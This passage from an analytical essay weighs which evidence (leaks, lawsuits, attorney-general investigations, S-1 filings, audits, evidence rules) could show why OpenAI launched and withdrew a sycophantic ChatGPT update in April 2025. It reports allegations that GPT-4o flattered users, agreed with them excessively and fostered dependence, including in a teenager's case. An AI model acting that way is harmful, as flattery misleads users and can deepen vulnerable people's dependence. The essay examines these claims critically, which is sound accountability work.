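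Better evaluations would do this if OpenAI published a pass mark before each launch. For example, it could say that it will not release a model that sides with both Maya and Tom in more than 10% of disputes. It could also let an outside group run the test in the app. Without a pass mark, managers can measure flattery accurately and release the model anyway. The promise to block launches would be stronger if the person who can block them had no growth target and had to record each decision.

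Telling users when a model changes helps them directly, because someone who knows it changed yesterday has a reason to distrust its suddenly enthusiastic replies. Developers would help auditors more by giving every version its own name and keeping it available to approved testers after withdrawing it. Auditors could then ask HH about Maya and Tom's quarrel and compare its answers with those of the next model OpenAI releases.

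## Using evidence the developer did not choose to publish

An outside audit can measure how much a chatbot flatters people, but not what managers were thinking when they withdrew a flattering version. Learning their reasons requires records from the time, and OpenAI has published only what it chose to. Leaks, former employees, lawsuits, state investigations and stock-market filings can reveal more.

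People also select the evidence that comes out through leaks and lawsuits. A leaker picks the document that worried them, and a plaintiff's lawyer may search a hundred thousand messages for the five most likely to shock a jury. Suppose that one in 200 messages about flattery is cynical at a company that cares about its users, and one in 20 at a company that doesn't. If staff at the caring company wrote 1,000 such messages, the chance that at least one was cynical is above 99%. So if someone finds one cynical message by searching, we learn almost nothing about which company wrote it. We would learn a lot from a random sample of 200 messages, because it would contain about one cynical message at the caring company and about ten at the other.

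Readers also need to know whether they are looking at an allegation, a document or a finding. An allegation is a claim that a plaintiff makes when filing a suit and has to prove later. A document, such as an email, shows what its author wrote, but not always what they believed. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing both sides.

### Leaks and former employees

Internal documents, such as the one on life advice that reached the *New York Times* in November 2026, tend to be candid, but they rarely leak with the replies to them. We can learn from a memo that a team was worried, but we would need the managers' reply to know what they thought of it.

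Former employees can describe how managers replied, though often about other matters. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team. Leike wrote that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with safety third. He left in May 2024, almost a year before the April update, and he worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, not on how a chatbot talks to users. If OpenAI's priorities stayed the same, his email helps to explain why managers launched HH because of its return rate. It is weaker evidence about why they withdrew it, since the withdrawal could also have protected revenue.

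Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, quit in February 2026 over the company's decision to introduce advertising. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), she alleged that OpenAI risked copying the way social media companies pursue engagement. She was probably sincere, since she gave up her job over this, but she was warning about the future, not reporting what managers had decided in April 2025.

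People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff. Contented colleagues tend to stay, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Either group's general opinion of management is weak evidence about what happened on one weekend. A specific claim that someone could check, such as the three employees' recollection of a Slack channel about sycophancy, is stronger evidence.

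### What a lawsuit can bring out

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can uncover messages that were not written for the public. Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose went to trial in 2026. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury saw emails, text messages and diary entries. In his diary in 2017, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself what he really wanted and wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?"

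A private diary is among the most candid kinds of evidence, but Brockman wrote that entry eight years before the April update, and he could have wanted both to be rich and to keep customers safe. The trial also did not settle what OpenAI's leaders had put first, because the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late and made no finding about their motives.

Discovery also leaves out some evidence, because a company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. If managers asked the lawyers on 27 April whether a flattering model could get OpenAI sued, that exchange will probably stay secret, while a safety researcher's plea on behalf of users could be disclosed. Discovery could therefore make a company look more caring than it was, even though the plaintiff's lawyers are looking for messages that make it look worse.

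Employees also write more carefully once they expect a court to read their messages, so OpenAI's messages from April 2025, written before any family had sued it over a death, are probably better evidence than its messages from 2026.

### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after the death of their son Adam. According to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege that GPT-4o cultivated a sycophantic psychological dependence in him. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product defectively, failed to warn people about it and deceived consumers.

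Their complaint says OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It says the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If this is right, OpenAI's systems detected the warning signs, but the figures don't show that anyone at the company saw them. A jury could blame OpenAI for failing to look, but judging what its managers cared about would require knowing whether they looked and what they did next.

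OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company also argued that the family had quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller logs under seal. OpenAI said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*. Sealing the logs protects his privacy, but it leaves the public with only the passages each side chose to describe.

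The Raines' suit was still under way that December. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (October 2026) noted that the families' allegations in the wrongful-death cases did not by themselves establish OpenAI's liability.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so he cannot have been using HH. If his parents are right about GPT-4o, it was already dangerously sycophantic before the update, and OpenAI's return to an earlier version on 28 April left much of the danger in place. To connect this with motive, their lawyers would have to find evidence that someone at OpenAI knew it at the time.

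### The states' letter, subpoenas and lawsuits

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and can demand records before they sue. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked for outside audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and for a way to tell users when a chatbot had given them psychologically harmful answers. Corrections made after the letter are harder to interpret, because any company that received it could have been acting to avoid a lawsuit. The letter is not evidence of why a company acted before then.

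The investigation by 42 attorneys general that Tech Times reported in June 2026 went further, with subpoenas for OpenAI's records on sycophancy and retention. These records are the most likely to show whether managers connected sycophancy with retention. But investigators obtain only what they ask for, and they often keep it confidential unless they go to court.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before discovery. Except for the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but doesn't know first-hand. Its main allegations about sycophancy have very different kinds of support.

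| Florida's allegation | Support in the complaint |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT tells users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" | A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations |
| ChatGPT agreed with a user named Allan Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91% | An examination of his chat logs by Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher |
| GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's post of 29 April 2025 |
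| Flattery leads people to buy subscriptions | The case of Brooks, who upgraded when ChatGPT told him his mathematical theory required it |
| OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to prolong conversations | Outside experts' opinions, but no internal document |

The evidence for the allegations gets weaker as they get closer to motive. Even the *Post*'s count is hard to interpret, because "yes" is often the right answer.

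Florida also applies OpenAI's admission too broadly. It uses OpenAI's phrase "overly supportive but disingenuous" to describe the model that Adam Raine and several others used "to devastating effect". OpenAI wrote that sentence about the April update, which Adam never used. GPT-4o may well have been disingenuous before the update, but OpenAI did not admit that in the quoted sentence. The quotation comes from the post announcing that OpenAI had withdrawn the update, yet Florida's factual allegations never mention the withdrawal. A plaintiff has no duty to argue the defendant's case, but someone who read only the complaint would not learn that OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

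The Florida attorney general's office accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings in its press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The closest example in the complaint concerns the original GPT-4o in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut the model's safety testing to a week to launch a day before a Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. If true, this suggests that Altman would put a launch date ahead of safety staff's objections, but those objections were about testing time, not flattery.

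Eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Kansas, filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to earn users' trust, according to a Reuters account in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accusing the company of building in "a trained tendency toward agreement" and of engineering ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors.

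OpenAI has conceded something like that trained tendency for the April update, but has never conceded that it was trying to make anyone use ChatGPT compulsively. The officials also described its conduct as a reckless pursuit of profit, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Recklessness is a different accusation from deliberate engineering, because a reckless company ignores a danger it doesn't want. The public evidence about the launch of HH fits recklessness better.

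Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that "no system is perfect", that the company had introduced protections suited to users' ages, and that it would keep improving them. In the remarks Mint quotes, he doesn't address why ChatGPT was agreeable.

Even a victory for the states might not answer that question. The definition of an unfair practice that Florida quotes includes conduct that is "substantially injurious to consumers", and a court could find such an injury without deciding why OpenAI caused it. Companies also often settle these cases without admitting anything, which would leave no finding. If a court ordered OpenAI to change ChatGPT, as the eight states want, obeying the order would not be evidence of concern for users.

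### What companies tell investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement, usually called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over serious omissions, so the company has a reason to mention risks it would leave out of an advertisement.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are "not yet fully understood". Anthropic also warned that it might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company told investors that it could face lawsuits and damage to its reputation if people thought its models were manipulative, whether or not anyone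 came to harm.

In an S-1, a company has to tell investors how they might lose money, so that last warning describes harm to users as harm to the company. A developer that cared deeply about its users would have to include the same warning, so it isn't proof that Anthropic worries about its brand and not its users.

In the filing, Anthropic disclosed a conflict between safety and other aims, writing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported from an earlier draft that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear, and that this spending competes with computing power and staff for money. Neither that article nor The New Republic quotes a passage that weighs safety against how often users return.

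Anthropic describes a business reason to please individual users. It calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. This weakens the argument that a developer with mostly business customers has little to gain from flattery, since a user who enjoys the praise may recommend the product at work.

The length of the warnings, 93 pages, is not very informative. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought most such documents were boilerplate and that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Customers may like to hear about such sacrifices and shareholders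 may not, so a company has reasons to sound more selfish in its S-1 than on its blog.

OpenAI filed its equivalent confidentially in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), and has not yet published it. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* says that the company must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and that Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027. In a document reported in March 2026, OpenAI described risks including lawsuits, high costs, a shortage of chips and dependence on partners, according to the Russian site Ferra.ru's *OpenAI увидела риски в зависимости от Microsoft*.

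A general warning in OpenAI's forthcoming S-1 that safety measures may reduce use would be weak evidence, because any developer could write one. The filing would provide much stronger evidence if it reported how many users the company lost after making ChatGPT less flattering, alongside its earlier forecast of that loss.

### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to internal records could examine launch decisions. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). An auditor could find out which evaluations the model did badly in and whether any of them measured flattery.

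Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the auditors will examine how chatbots treat their users. The standards could cover who may approve a launch over testers' objections, or only security and dangerous capabilities.

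Auditors whom a company chooses and pays may hesitate to embarrass it. Even when they confirm that managers recorded a reason for a decision, they may not be able to tell whether it was the real one. A pattern across many launches would be harder to disguise than the motive for a single decision.

### When an admission becomes evidence

Florida's use of OpenAI's April post shows that a developer takes a risk when it explains a mistake. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives some protection to a company that corrects one. If the company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody can use that step to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

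The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. First, a repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also make improvements after accidents that were no one's fault. The committee cited a Victorian judge who refused to assume that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Second, the committee did not want to discourage anyone from making things safer.

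A judge may still admit evidence of the repair for other purposes. If OpenAI disputed that it could have offered a less flattering model, a plaintiff could answer that the company restored one within days. If a manager testified that HH was as safe as anyone could have made it, the rollback could help contradict that testimony. If a company denied that it owned or controlled a product, a plaintiff could also use a repair to prove that it did.

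Rule 407 also covers only steps taken after the injury. Someone whom HH harmed on 26 April could not use the rollback to prove that the model was defective. But if someone was harmed in June, after the rollback, the rule would not stop a lawyer from using it to show that OpenAI knew flattery could be dangerous.

The federal rule doesn't govern the states' and the Raines' cases, because they sued in state courts. Florida's rule is similar to the federal one. California's is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The Raines' claim about ChatGPT's design is a strict liability claim.

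Rule 407 also protects repairs better than explanations. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule does not cover a company's own analysis of what went wrong. A judge might therefore exclude evidence of the rollback but let the jury read much of OpenAI's account of the mistake. A developer that restores the old model without explaining why gives its opponents less evidence to use in court than one that also publishes an explanation.

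This makes OpenAI's second explanation, with its admission about the testers, somewhat better evidence of sincerity. But the company may not have foreseen the danger, since no family had yet sued it over a death. The fuller second explanation has also done the company little harm in Florida, which quoted the short first one and didn't cite the second in its factual allegations.

### Whether admitting self-interest helps

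Lawyers have reason to advise a company to say little, but marketing research suggests that customers can reward frankness about motives. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003). In two experiments, they described a company's socially useful activity to participants, varying how obviously the company would benefit and whether it claimed to act only for the public good or also acknowledged its own gain.

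Forehand and Grier concluded that people object less to a company's self-interest than to its pretending to have none. Participants in their study thought worst of the company when its gain was obvious and it claimed purely public motives. They were less skeptical when the company acknowledged the gain. Skepticism hurt the company most when participants considered its reasons before rating it.

OpenAI stood to gain from ending the scandal in April 2025, but neither of its explanations that spring gave this as a reason for the withdrawal. Readers like the participants in Forehand and Grier's experiments would have been less suspicious if OpenAI had added that the complaints were hurting the company. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments dealt with companies' good works, not the withdrawal of a harmful product. They also measured what people thought of a company, not whether it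 was telling the truth.

A developer that knows about this research has a reason to admit self-interest even if it cares only about its brand, so the admission would not show that it was sincere. An admission of fault deserves more weight because it is riskier. Saying "this was good for our business too" may win over customers with little risk, but a plaintiff could show a jury the statement "our testers objected and we launched it anyway."
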